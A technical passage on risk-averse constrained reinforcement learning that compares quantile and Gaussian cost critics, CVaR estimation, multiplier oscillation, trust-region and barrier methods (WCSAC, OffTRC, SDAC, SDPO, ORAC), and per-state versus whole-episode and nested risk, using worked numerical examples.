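The targets come from the distributional Bellman equation. For a recorded step, the algorithm compares every output for the current state and action with every output for the next one:

δᵢⱼ = c + γθⱼ(s′, a′) − θᵢ(s, a)

The loss for θᵢ is the average over j of the quantile losses of δᵢⱼ, and the total loss is their sum over i. Implementations usually replace the quantile loss with a quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and therefore smoother near zero, though it can bias the estimated quantiles.

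Training minimises the quantile loss because its gradients can be estimated from samples without bias, unlike those of the Wasserstein distance. Dabney and colleagues also proved that a backup followed by reduction to the N quantiles is still a γ-contraction in the version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the largest gap between quantiles. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to a unique answer, but it may not be the true distribution because every step includes that reduction.

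One test of the learned distribution used a small grid world with two rooms, random wind and a single reward at the goal. The reference distribution came from 1,000 simulated runs. With 32 quantiles and 10,000 training episodes, the method brought the Wasserstein distance between the learned and reference distributions close to its minimum, even though the true distribution had several peaks. The distance averages over all quantiles, so this test provides little evidence about the accuracy of the most extreme ones.

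To estimate the CVaR of cost, the algorithm averages the highest αN outputs, counting part of one output if αN is not a whole number. With 200 quantiles and α = 0.1, that is the top 20. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains a quantile cost critic with the Huber loss and uses the critic to approximate CVaR. *BCPPO* (2026) still includes Gaussian critics, along with quantile critics, in its comparison methods.

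### Implicit quantile networks

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN), which replaces QR-DQN's list of outputs with a function Zᵤ(s, a) that estimates the u-quantile for any u between 0 and 1. To take u as an input, the network computes cos(πiu) for i from 0 to 63, passes these values through a learned layer, and multiplies the result element by element with its features of the state. Later layers turn the combined features into the quantile estimate.

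At each update, the algorithm draws one set of levels uᵢ for the predictions and another set vⱼ for the targets, all uniformly between 0 and 1. The errors have the same form as before:

δᵢⱼ = c + γZ_{vⱼ}(s′, a′) − Z_{uᵢ}(s, a)

The loss is again a quantile Huber loss, with each uᵢ as the quantile level. On six Atari games, Dabney and colleagues found that eight levels in each set were enough for most of the long-term benefit. However, they measured average reward, and a tail estimate uses only the levels that fall in the tail. At α = 0.1, eight random levels all fall outside the tail 43% of the time.

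Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, gave WCSAC an IQN cost critic. To estimate CVaR, they draw K quantile levels uniformly between 1 − α and 1 and average the network's outputs. (For rewards, where low outcomes are bad, the levels lie between 0 and α.) In the worked example at α = 0.1, the levels lie between 0.9 and 1. An exact network returns 51 for levels above 0.96, which make up 40% of that range, and 1 for the rest, so the average approaches 0.4 × 51 + 0.6 × 1 = 21 as K grows. With K = 32, the random choice of levels alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 4.3.

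This procedure is more accurate than Yang and colleagues' published definition of CVaR, which is the expected cost given that cost is at least VaR. In the example, VaR is 1 and every outcome costs at least 1, so that definition gives the ordinary mean, 3.

Because these estimates are of discounted cost, Yang and colleagues convert the episode budget to a discounted one by multiplying it by (1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T), where T is the maximum number of steps. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that every step has the same cost, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct.

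### What each representation cannot express

Representation error occurs when a critic's outputs cannot describe the true distribution, and it can be large even with unlimited data and perfect training. The highest of N fixed quantiles is at level 1 − 1/(2N), so if the worst outcome has a probability below 1/(2N), it lies above that level and affects none of the outputs. With ten quantiles, the highest level is 0.95. In the worked example, 96% of outcomes cost 1, so all ten quantiles equal 1, and the estimated CVaR is 1 instead of 21. The estimated mean is also 1 instead of 3, which is less accurate than an ordinary critic's estimate would be.

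More quantiles help, but not steadily:

| Quantiles N | Highest level | Outputs equal to 51 | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 13 | 0.962 | 1 | 4.8 | 39.5 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 1 | 3.5 | 26.0 |
| 32 | 0.984 | 1 | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 8 | 3.0 | 21.0 |

The rare outcome first appears in the approximation at N = 13, but with probability 1/13, nearly twice its true value. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles for QR-DQN on Atari. That number represents this example exactly, but would still miss an outcome with a probability below 0.25%.

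Backups can turn a small omission into a large one. Suppose each step of a 1,000-step episode has an independent 0.1% chance of incurring a cost of 50. At the last step, all 200 exact quantiles are zero. The target for the step before combines those zeros with another 0.1% chance, so its quantiles are zero too, and the same happens at every earlier step. The critic therefore predicts no cost for the whole episode, although 63% of episodes incur one.

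An IQN has no highest level, so it can in principle represent rarer outcomes, but its accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% affects only levels above 0.999, which training samples once in a thousand draws, and the network has to fit a sharp jump there. Neither kind of quantile critic guarantees that its outputs are in order, so the estimated 95% quantile can be lower than the 90% one. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes later variants that enforce the order, and one that learns expectiles (a relative of quantiles that also depends on the size of deviations) alongside the quantiles.

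A Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance does register rare costs, because they raise both numbers. It then spreads them over a bell curve. Its near-perfect estimate in the worked example is a coincidence of α = 0.1:

| Tail fraction α | True CVaR | Gaussian CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 20.2 |
| 0.05 | 41 | 23.2 |
| 0.02 | 51 | 26.7 |

Whether the Gaussian overstates or understates CVaR depends on the distribution as well as on α. The earlier policy, which costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the others, has a Gaussian CVaR of 62.7 at α = 0.1, against a true value of 100. If half the episodes cost 100, the Gaussian CVaR is 137.7, which is more than any episode costs. For a distribution with two sharp peaks and α = 0.1, the Gaussian understates CVaR when the higher-cost peak has between about 4% and 25% of the probability, and overstates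 it otherwise.

An inaccurate CVaR estimate can still be useful for choosing between actions. Tang and colleagues used their Gaussian critic to maximise the CVaR of reward in two simulated driving tasks, a left turn across traffic and a highway merge. A collision scored −50 and a success between 10 and 60, so the outcomes were far from normally distributed. Even so, policies trained for smaller α collided less often, though they took longer to finish. The critic only had to give safer actions better scores. A CVaR constraint also compares the estimate with a budget, so a cost estimate that is too low makes an unsafe policy look acceptable even if it ranks the actions correctly.

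### The SpyGame experiments

Yang and colleagues tested this with a toy problem in which they could control the shape of the cost distribution. In SpyGame, a spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each of a series of missions. The reward, useful information, is uniformly random between −0.25 + a and 0.75 + a + 0.5a². The cost, traces left behind, is uniformly random between 0.5a and 1.5a. Riskier missions therefore yield more information and leave more traces on average.

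In the one-peaked version, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. Total cost is a sum of many independent costs, so it is approximately normally distributed. In the two-peaked version, the budget is 15 and a spy whose average reward is 0.15 or less after five missions has to retire. These early retirees have low total costs, which produces a second peak.

The team trained WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and with an IQN critic for 30,000 steps each, using small networks, and then ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. With α = 1, which makes CVaR the mean, both versions approximately met the limit in both games. The results at α = 0.1 differed:

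| Game | Gaussian critic | IQN critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One peak, budget 25 | CVaR within budget | CVaR within budget, slightly closer to it |
| Two peaks, budget 15 | CVaR over budget | CVaR within budget |

They then trained policies at a range of tail fractions α, with five runs for each. In the two-peaked game, the IQN version kept CVaR within budget at every α. The Gaussian version did so only for α between 0.7 and 1. Below that range, it exceeded the budget by more as α fell.

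Yang and colleagues attribute the violations to the Gaussian critic understating the tail, but this explanation is incomplete given the rules of the game. Rewards are lowest at a = 0, where the average of five falls to 0.15 or below with probability 22.5%. If the check happens once, at least 77.5% of spies therefore complete all their missions under any policy, so the high-cost peak is much larger than the other. A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance should then overstate CVaR at the start of an episode. The Gaussian critic may have learned the wrong variance, or the violations may come from how WCSAC uses the estimate. The experiment shows that the Gaussian version failed where the IQN version succeeded, but not that the Gaussian assumption alone was responsible.

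The IQN version also became less precise at small α. As α fell, the CVaR of both versions moved further from the budget in both games, and results varied more between runs in the one-peaked game. The IQN version became too cautious, keeping CVaR further below the budget than necessary, and its expected reward fell. In the one-peaked game, the Gaussian version was more cautious than the IQN version. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may estimate the spread and shape of a distribution less accurately than its mean.

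## Changing the policy when the estimated tail exceeds the budget

A tail estimate makes a policy safer only if the policy update uses it. SAC-Lagrangian penalizes each action by λ times its mean cost, and the most direct change is to replace that mean with CVaR, as WCSAC does. Other methods avoid multipliers like λ that carry over between updates, because they tend to overshoot.

### WCSAC step by step

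In WCSAC, the agent acts with its current policy and stores every step as a record of state, action, reward, cost and next state. At each learning step, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues draws a random batch of records and does the following:

1. It updates two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a policy that seeks out high predictions will also find those that are too high by mistake.
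2. It updates the cost critic, which is either Gaussian or an IQN. The targets come from a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps training stable.
3. For each stored state s, it draws a new action a from the current policy and computes CVaR(s, a), the estimated CVaR of the cost from there onwards.
4. It updates the actor to lower E[β log π(a|s) − Qʳ(s, a) + λ CVaR(s, a)].
5. It updates the multiplier to lower E[λ (d − CVaR(s, a))], which adds η(E[CVaR(s, a)] − d) to λ.

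The actor update moves the policy towards choosing each action with probability proportional to exp((Qʳ − λ CVaR)/β). The risky action from the earlier example costs 1 and then, with probability 0.04, another 50, so its mean cost is 3 and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 21. Suppose the alternative is a steady action that has the same reward and always costs 5, with λ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and d = 10.

| Method | Penalty, risky action | Penalty, steady action | Preference | Change in λ if the policy takes the risky action |
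| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.3 | 0.5 | risky, 1.5 to 1 | −7η |
| WCSAC | 2.1 | 0.5 | steady, 25 to 1 | +11η |

The swap therefore changes both the ranking of the actions and the direction in which λ moves.

Setting α = 1 gives the same losses as SAC-Lagrangian. In the Gaussian version, the factor that multiplies the standard deviation falls from 1.755 at α = 0.1 to 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 1, which leaves only the mean. In the IQN version, the quantile levels at α = 1 range from 0 to 1, so the average of the predicted quantiles is the mean. An IQN still learns this mean through quantile regression, so it may predict a slightly different value from an ordinary critic.

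Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose CVaR is within d at every step. But WCSAC has a single multiplier, which depends on the average CVaR over the stored states, so a low CVaR in some states can offset a high one in others. Yang and colleagues argue that stored states can replace starting states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because each visited state can then count as a new start. They report that this also works well in practice outside those conditions, but such a limit may not bound the risk of a whole episode.

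### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier update adds up past violations. While the cost estimate is above budget, λ keeps rising, so it peaks when the estimate reaches the budget. The penalty is then too large and makes the policy more cautious than necessary. λ falls only while the estimate is below budget, and it is too low by the time the estimate climbs back.

A simple model shows the cycle. Suppose each round of training changes the estimated CVaR by −10(λ − 5), so it falls when λ is above 5 and rises when λ is below 5. The budget is 25, the step size η is 0.1, and training starts with λ = 5 and a CVaR of 45. Each round updates λ first, then the policy. The last two columns add a correction explained below.

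| Round | λ, usual update | CVaR | λ with correction | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 7 | 25 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 4.1 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 45 | 5.2 | 29.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 45 | 5.5 | 24.1 |

With the usual update, round 6 returns to the starting point and the cycle repeats indefinitely. CVaR averages 25 over the cycle, exactly on budget, but the policy exceeds the budget in a third of the rounds and gives up reward in another third.

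Changing the step size does not stop these swings. Yang and colleagues recommend a larger learning rate for the multiplier than for the networks, because a slow multiplier takes too long to make the policy safe. In the model, doubling η to 0.2 makes λ swing between 1 and 9 instead of between 3 and 7, and shortens the cycle to four rounds. Real training adds further delays because the cost critic needs time to adjust to each policy change.

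In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treat this as a problem in control engineering. The usual update is integral control, which sets a control signal from the accumulated error. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the measurement is changing. With J for the measured cost, the multiplier becomes

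λ = max(0, K_P (J − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J − J_prev))

where I is the running sum of past errors, which the method keeps from falling below zero, J_prev is an earlier measurement, and the designer sets the three constants K. The proportional term reduces λ as soon as the cost starts to fall, without waiting for the running sum to unwind. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the budget, and the inner maximum prevents it from lowering λ when the cost falls.

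The correction in the table is a proportional term with K_P = 0.05. It makes the first response stronger, with λ at 8 instead of 7, but it shrinks the swings and keeps CVaR within 1 of the budget from round 8 onwards. Stooke and colleagues designed the method for mean cost. J can be a CVaR estimate instead, but such estimates are noisier than means, and the proportional and derivative terms pass that noise directly into λ.

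Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, report that WCSAC learned policies that did not move at all on two tasks, one with a simulated four-legged robot and one with a wheeled robot. They attribute this to unstable training under the Lagrangian method. They also say that many violations early in training can leave WCSAC too cautious. This fits the model, in which a long run of violations builds up a large λ and only a long run below budget removes it. But the methods that did better in their tests differed from WCSAC in more than the multiplier. They did not compare WCSAC with a copy that has a damped multiplier, which would have been a fairer test.

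### Setting the multiplier from completed episodes

The multiplier λ can also fall while the policy is still unsafe if the critic underestimates the tail. A PID controller would not fix this, because it would use the same wrong estimate. SL-SAC, the algorithm in the 2026 paper *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, instead updates its multiplier by comparing the budget with the CVaR of recorded costs from recent complete episodes. A biased critic therefore cannot by itself make an unsafe policy appear to meet the budget in this comparison. The actor still needs a critic, because an episode's total cost does not show which actions caused it.

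A CVaR estimate from recent episodes is noisy because few of them fall in the tail. Suppose 1% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50. A window of the last 100 episodes contains no high-cost episode 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. It contains exactly one 37% of the time, when the estimate is correct, and two or more 26% of the time, when the estimate is 100 or higher. A longer window reduces this noise but includes more episodes from older policies, which adds to the delay that makes multipliers oscillate.

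### OffTRC: limiting each change of policy

Trust-region methods such as CPO avoid the accumulated multiplier by solving a small constrained problem at every update, which keeps the new policy close to the current one (within the trust region). Kim and Oh extended this approach to tail risk in OffTRC, which is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from steps recorded under earlier policies. Its constraint is

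J_C + k √(J_S − J_C²) ≤ d, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where J_C is the expected discounted cost of an episode and J_S is the expected square of that cost. The square root is the standard deviation, so this is the Gaussian formula for CVaR, applied from the start of an episode.

To use the constraint, the algorithm must predict J_C and J_S for a policy it has not yet run. OffTRC does this with surrogates, approximations that are accurate for small changes of policy. Let π be the current policy, π′ the candidate and μ the mixture of older policies that produced the stored data. The surrogate for the mean is

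J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[(π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · A(s, a)]

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π. The expectation is taken over stored steps. The ratio corrects for the change in action probabilities. If the older policies chose an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.3, that step gets a weight of 1.5. The surrogate for J_S has the same form but uses an advantage for squared cost and replaces γ with γ², because squaring a discounted cost also squares the discount.

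The surrogates ignore that a new policy also visits different states. Kim and Oh prove that, if episode cost is Gaussian, the true CVaR of π′ exceeds the surrogate value by at most a constant times

D(μ, π′) · D(π, π′)

where D is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between two policies' action distributions. The error bound is therefore zero if the policy does not change, and small if the change is small.

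OffTRC does not enforce this bound directly, because doing so would allow only tiny updates. It drops the error term and instead limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π′. If K is the divergence between the stored data's policy and the current one, the limit is

δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4))

The limit on each OffTRC update shrinks as the policy moves further from its data. With δ = 0.001, the value Kim and Oh use, the limit is 0.001 when K = 0, and it falls to 38% of that when K = 0.001 and to 8% when K = 0.01. Because the solver also replaces the reward and the constraint with linear approximations, the theorem supports the design but does not guarantee that every update stays within budget in practice.

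Sometimes, for example at the start of training, no nearby policy satisfies the constraint. OffTRC then takes the step that most reduces the estimated CVaR, regardless of its effect on reward.

### SDAC: restoring several constraints at once

That fallback is less clear-cut with several constraints, such as limits on a robot's tilt, height and foot timing. The simple approach is to pick one violated constraint, reduce it, and then move on to the next, but fixing one can make another worse. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, address this with SDAC, the safe distributional actor-critic. If no policy within the trust region satisfies all the constraints, SDAC finds a step x in the policy's parameters by solving a quadratic programme (a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints):

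minimise ½ xᵀHx subject to gᵢᵀx + cᵢ ≤ 0 for every constraint i

The matrix H measures how much a step changes the policy, and gᵢ is the gradient of constraint i, so gᵢᵀx is the predicted change in that constraint's value. For a violated constraint, cᵢ is the reduction needed to meet the budget with a small margin, capped at the largest reduction possible within the trust region. For a constraint with room to spare, cᵢ is negative, so the constraint's value may rise by at most the spare amount. If the solution lies outside the trust region, SDAC shortens it without changing its direction.

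Suppose the policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix and the trust region allows steps of length up to 1. Both constraints are far over budget, with gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). Reducing only the first constraint gives the step (−1, 0), which lowers it by 1 but raises the other by 0.6. The quadratic programme gives (−1, −2), which SDAC shortens to (−0.45, −0.89) to fit the trust region. This step lowers each constraint by 0.45.

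Kim and colleagues prove that this method satisfies all the constraints after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with a margin and that each constraint is a convex function of the policy's parameters. Convexity is a strong assumption for a neural network, although they note that it is common in work on learning several tasks at once. In their tests on legged robots, SDAC met all its constraints sooner than a version that handled one constraint at a time. Those tests set α = 1, so they evaluate how SDAC handles several constraints but do not test its control of tail risk.

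### Why the mean-plus-standard-deviation constraint is not coherent

SDAC has a quantile critic, but it reduces the critic's outputs to a mean and a standard deviation and applies the same formula as OffTRC. This reduction discards most of what the critic has learned about the tail.

Kim and colleagues call the formula a mean-std constraint, and concede that it is not a coherent risk measure and may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. It is not coherent because it lacks monotonicity, so lowering some costs can raise the measured risk. At α = 0.1, a policy that costs 100 in every episode has a value of 100, since its standard deviation is zero. If half of those episodes cost nothing instead, the mean falls to 50 but the standard deviation rises to 50, which gives the value of 137.7 found earlier. With a budget of 110, the constraint allows the first policy and forbids the second, even though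 the second never costs more and costs nothing in half of its episodes.

This can push training in the wrong direction. Differentiating the formula shows that raising an outcome's cost lowers the measured risk if that cost is more than 1/k standard deviations below the mean (0.57 at α = 0.1). An actor can therefore move toward satisfying the constraint by raising the cost of its lowest-cost episodes. The Gaussian version of WCSAC has the same weakness because it uses the same formula at each state.

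The formula can also understate CVaR, as it does for the earlier policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a multiplier of √((1 − α)/α), which equals 3 at α = 0.1, prevents this for every distribution. For that policy, it gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100, the true CVaR. But for normally distributed costs, it adds 3 standard deviations when 1.755 would be enough, and it does not restore monotonicity.

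### A barrier in place of a multiplier

The method of Zhang and Weng, SDPO (safe distributional policy optimization), avoids the mean-std formula. It accepts any risk measure ρ that one can compute and differentiate from the critic's output, including CVaR from an IQN, and it keeps ρ below the budget by maximising

J(π) + ln(d − ρ)/h

where J(π) is a reward objective that discourages large changes of policy and h is a positive constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as ρ approaches d, so it acts as a barrier. Differentiating it gives

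∇J − ∇ρ/(h(d − ρ))

so the barrier has the same effect as a multiplier of 1/(h(d − ρ)). With d = 25 and h = 20, this weight is 0.003 when ρ = 10, 0.05 when ρ = 24 and 0.5 when ρ = 24.9. Because it depends only on the current gap, it cannot build up over a run of violations as λ does.

When ρ is the mean, standard theory gives its gradient with respect to the policy. Non-linear measures such as CVaR have no ready formula, so Zhang and Weng connect the actor network to the cost critic and differentiate through both. The resulting gradient is exact for the networks, but it reflects the policy's real risk only as accurately as the critic does.

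The barrier reduces reward even when it works as intended, because it keeps the policy away from the boundary, where the best reward often lies. Zhang and Weng prove that with one constraint the loss is at most 1/h in the units of J, or 0.05 when h = 20. The proof requires the optimum to be the only stationary point of the corresponding Lagrangian, which is hard to ensure with neural networks. They also acknowledge that learning from experience does not solve the problem exactly.

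SDPO needs a safe starting policy, because for a policy already over budget the barrier would take the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. Zhang and Weng suggest standing still for a robot and holding cash for an investor, or training first in an imperfect simulator. OffTRC and SDAC can start from an unsafe policy, whereas SDPO aims to keep every policy safe throughout training. An inaccurate critic or too large an update can still push an SDPO policy over the budget.

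### When caution stops exploration

All these methods need data on the actions the agent might take, and a cautious policy may never collect it. The agent corrects an underestimate of an untried action's risk by taking the action and incurring the cost, but if the critic overestimates the risk, the agent avoids the action and the error remains. Constraining CVaR instead of the mean makes such errors more likely to persist because fewer actions appear to be within budget.

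In the grid world *GuardedMaze*, a short route to the goal has a higher reward and a lower average cost than a longer one, but a guard occasionally appears and pushes the cost far over budget. The longer route has a fixed cost within the budget, so it is the right choice under a tail constraint. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-neutral agent took the short route, while WCSAC never reached the goal by either route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* attributes WCSAC's failure to overestimating the cost of the long route.

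This offers another explanation for the robots that Kim and Oh found standing still. A multiplier that is too large and a cost estimate that is too high both increase the product λ CVaR(s, a), so the actor responds to them in the same way. One could tell them apart by running the route many times and comparing its actual costs with the critic's estimate. WCSAC's settings may also contribute, since Yang and colleagues recommend a low minimum level of randomness, or none, to make the final policy more predictable.

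ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic), the algorithm that the exploration paper introduces, extends WCSAC by using separate policies for learning and for collecting data. The target policy is the cautious one that training is meant to produce. The exploration policy only chooses actions during training. It shifts the centre of the target policy's action distribution towards actions that maximise

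Q̂ʳ(s, a) − λ̄ Q̂ᶜ(s, a)

where Q̂ʳ is an optimistic estimate of reward, Q̂ᶜ is an optimistic estimate of the CVaR of cost, and the weight λ̄ rises when Q̂ᶜ is above the budget and falls when it is below.

Both estimates depend on how much the critics disagree. For reward, ORAC averages the predictions of two critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation. For cost, it trains several quantile critics from different random starting weights. At each quantile level, it subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their average, then computes CVaR from these lowered quantiles.

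Suppose the budget is 10 and, for the long route, one cost critic estimates every tail quantile at 8 and another at 16. Their average CVaR is 12, so a cautious agent avoids the route. Their standard deviation is 4, so subtracting it once gives 8, and the exploration policy can try the route. If the true cost is 9, both estimates move towards 9 as data arrives, and the target policy learns to treat the route as within budget. On the short route, the estimates converge on a high tail cost, so the optimistic estimate stays high. The amount subtracted therefore shrinks with experience, but the estimate still includes the risk from the guard. In the maze, ORAC found the long route.

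Optimism about cost may lead the exploration policy into places that really are harmful, because the critics also disagree there when the agent has little data. ORAC therefore suits training in a simulator, where a violation does no damage, better than training on a real robot. Optimism also helps little when the critics' estimates are all too high by a similar amount, because the optimistic estimate is then hardly lower than the average and the agent still stays away. If every policy must be safe during training as well, SDPO is closer to the requirement, but its barrier does not correct an overestimated cost on a route that the agent never tries.

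## Risk over whole episodes and risk from the current state

WCSAC and related methods compute CVaR from a critic's prediction of the discounted cost-to-go from one state and action. A safety requirement usually concerns C, the undiscounted total cost over a complete episode. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the two are related but that one cannot replace the other. The cost-to-go leaves out costs incurred before the current state and gives later costs less weight.

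Even without discounting, a per-state limit, which caps the CVaR of cost-to-go from each state, can be too weak in some problems and too strict in others because it counts cost only from that state onward.

### Per-state limits that are too weak

Let α = 0.5 and d = 10, and suppose an episode can start in one of two states. An episode from state 1 costs 20 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. An episode from state 2 always costs 10. The worst half of outcomes from state 1 is an even mix of 20s and zeros, so state 1 has a CVaR of 10. State 2 also has a CVaR of 10, so both states meet the limit.

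If the two starts are equally likely, an episode costs 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.375. The worst half then contains all the 20s and fills up with 10s:

CVaR = (0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 10)/0.5 = 12.5

The policy is over budget when risk is measured over whole episodes, even though it is within budget from each starting state. The per-state calculation takes the worst half of each state's outcomes, which for state 1 includes some zeros. The whole-episode calculation replaces those zeros with 10s from state 2.

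The error always has this sign. Let S be the start state, and let ν* be the threshold that attains the minimum in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for the whole-episode CVaR. Then

CVaR(C) = E[ν* + (1/α) E[(C − ν*)⁺ | S]] ≥ E[CVaR(C | S)]

The equality splits the expectation by start state. The inequality holds because CVaR(C | S) uses the best threshold for each state, so its value is no higher than the value at the shared threshold ν*. In the example, state 1's best threshold is 0, which gives 10. The shared threshold ν* = 10 gives 10 + 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 15 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, which average to 12.5.

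So the average of conditional CVaRs is at most the overall CVaR, whatever S stands for. S could be the state halfway through an episode, or the result of a coin toss between two policies, as in the earlier mixture of two policies with a CVaR of 25 each, which had a CVaR of 35. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) use the reward version of this inequality to ignore randomised policies when minimising risk in a one-step problem, since a mixture is never less risky than the average of its parts.

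If every start state meets the CVaR limit d and costs are never negative, the whole-episode CVaR is at most 2d. Each start state S then has some threshold ν between 0 and d with E[(C − ν)⁺ | S] ≤ α(d − ν), which is at most αd. Raising the threshold from ν to d cannot increase the excess, so averaging over start states gives E[(C − d)⁺] ≤ αd. The whole-episode CVaR is therefore at most d + αd/α = 2d.

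An algorithm that limits only the average of the conditional CVaRs, as WCSAC does with its single multiplier, does not provide this protection. Suppose α = 0.1 and one start state in ten always leads to a cost of 100, while the others lead to no cost. The conditional CVaRs are 100 and 0, and their average is 10, but the whole-episode CVaR is 100. Because the start state determines the cost, the CVaR from each state equals that cost, so limiting the average CVaR here is the same as limiting the expected cost.

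Kim and colleagues criticise WCSAC for constraining the expectation of a risk measure instead of the risk of the total cost. They say this is why WCSAC's costs hardly changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1 in their tests on four navigation tasks. The explanation is plausible because hazards in tasks of this kind can move to new places at each reset. A critic that receives information about the layout conditions on it, so its CVaR leaves out the risk of getting an unlucky layout. But Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation separately from other possible causes, such as an unstable multiplier, and costs did fall in Yang and colleagues' own experiments when α was lowered from 1 to 0.5.

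Besides arguing that each visited state can count as a new start, Yang and colleagues say that the replay buffer, the store of past steps, comes to resemble the current policy's own experience as training goes on. This answers an objection about which states enter the average, but the inequality comes from the averaging itself and holds even if the algorithm samples states perfectly.

### Per-state limits that are too strict

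Suppose α is still 0.5 and half of all episodes cost 10 whatever the agent does. In the other half, the agent reaches a state where it can accept a sure cost of 4 or take a gamble that costs 0 or 6 with equal probability. Measured from that state, CVaR is 4 for the sure cost and 6 for the gamble. A rule that penalizes or limits CVaR state by state therefore favors the sure cost, and any limit between 4 and 6 in that state forbids the gamble.

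The episodes that cost 10 make up the worst half, so the whole-episode CVaR is 10 with either choice. The gamble also has the lower mean cost, 3 instead of 4. If it also earns more reward, an agent that avoids it loses that reward without reducing tail risk.

Yang and colleagues define safety as meeting the limit in every state the policy can reach, which is stricter than limiting the CVaR over whole episodes. Suppose that α = 0.1, the budget is 25, and 4% of episodes end up in a state where a cost of 50 is unavoidable. With no other costs, the whole-episode CVaR is 0.04 × 50/0.1 = 20, which is within budget. The CVaR from the bad state is 50, which is over budget, so a policy that reaches that state even rarely doesn't meet the definition.

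### Time consistency and nested risk

If the unavoidable cost in the gambling example is 0 instead of 10, the worst half of episodes is the half in which the agent has a choice. With the certain option, these episodes all cost 4, so the whole-episode CVaR is 4. With the gamble, half of them cost 6 and the other half cost 0, so the whole-episode CVaR is 3.

A designer who compares the two plans before the episode starts prefers the gamble, which has a CVaR of 3 against 4 for the certain cost. An agent that recomputes CVaR on reaching the state prefers the certain cost, at 4 against 6, although nothing unexpected has happened in between. At the start, every episode that reaches the choice belongs to the tail, so the designer compares average costs over all those episodes. On arrival, the agent considers only the worst half of the remaining outcomes.

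A risk measure is time consistent if it never produces such a reversal. More exactly, if two plans have the same costs up to some later step, and the first is no riskier than the second in every state the agent might then be in, the first must also be no riskier now. The mean has this property, but whole-episode CVaR does not. This makes CVaR awkward for dynamic programming, which works backwards and assumes that the best choice for the remaining steps is also part of the best whole plan. It also means the best action can depend on how the agent got to its current state (Godbout and Durand, 2025, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*).

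One way out is to change the measure. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) distinguishes static risk, assessed on the total cost, from dynamic risk, which nests one assessment inside another at each stage. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the nested approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. With CVaR as the one-step measure, the nested risk R of an action satisfies

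R(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ CVaR[R(s′, a′)]

where the CVaR is over the next state and action. This is the Bellman equation for cost with CVaR in place of the expectation.

Nested risk has most of the practical advantages of the mean. The critic needs only one number for each state and action instead of a distribution. Repeated backups converge for a fixed policy because the CVaRs of two sets of predictions differ by no more than the largest gap between the predictions. The agent needs no record of the past, and a plan that is best at the start remains best later.

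Nested CVaR, however, does not describe the worst α fraction of episodes. Suppose each of 100 steps has an independent 10% chance of costing 1, and α = 0.1. The CVaR of each step is 1, and nesting adds these up to 100 without discounting. An episode costs that much only if all 100 steps incur the cost, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The mean episode cost is 10, and the whole-episode CVaR is about 15.5. With a budget of 25, a nested limit would reject a policy that comfortably meets the whole-episode limit.

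Nested risk can also be less cautious than whole-episode risk. In the example with two start states, each state has a CVaR of 10, so the nested risk is the CVaR of a constant 10, which is 10, while the whole-episode CVaR is 12.5. A designer who wants to re-apply the same caution at every step can reasonably use nested risk, but if the requirement is about the worst tenth of episodes, nested risk can be too high or too low.

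### Picking the action with the lowest CVaR

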